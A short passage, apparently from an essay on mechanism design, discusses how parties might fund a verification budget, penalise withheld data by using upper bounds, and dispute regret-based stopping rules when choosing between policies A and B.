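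The parties might find it easier to agree on a verification budget before the verifier starts, when each might still gain or lose from slack in the certified bounds. But they can often guess in advance whose requirement will be harder to verify, particularly if it depends on human behaviour. A regulator or public funder could instead set the budget and pay for it. The parties would still have a reason to lobby that body, but neither could block a proof by refusing to pay.

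The parties could also penalise a party that withholds data by using its upper bound instead of its lower one. If the upper bound is s above the true probability, the households get 0.90 − s/2 on the dial, so they would want to reduce the uncertainty. But this would be unfair if the interval were wide because storms and human behaviour are hard to model. Someone would have to judge whether the household body was withholding information or had a requirement that was hard to model.

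The parties could also dispute a stopping rule based on regret. Suppose they agree to stop verifying once the chosen policy's product can be at most 0.0020 below the best available. Even this small tolerance could let them settle on A instead of B, which would raise the operator's true probability by 0.04 and lower the households' by 0.05.
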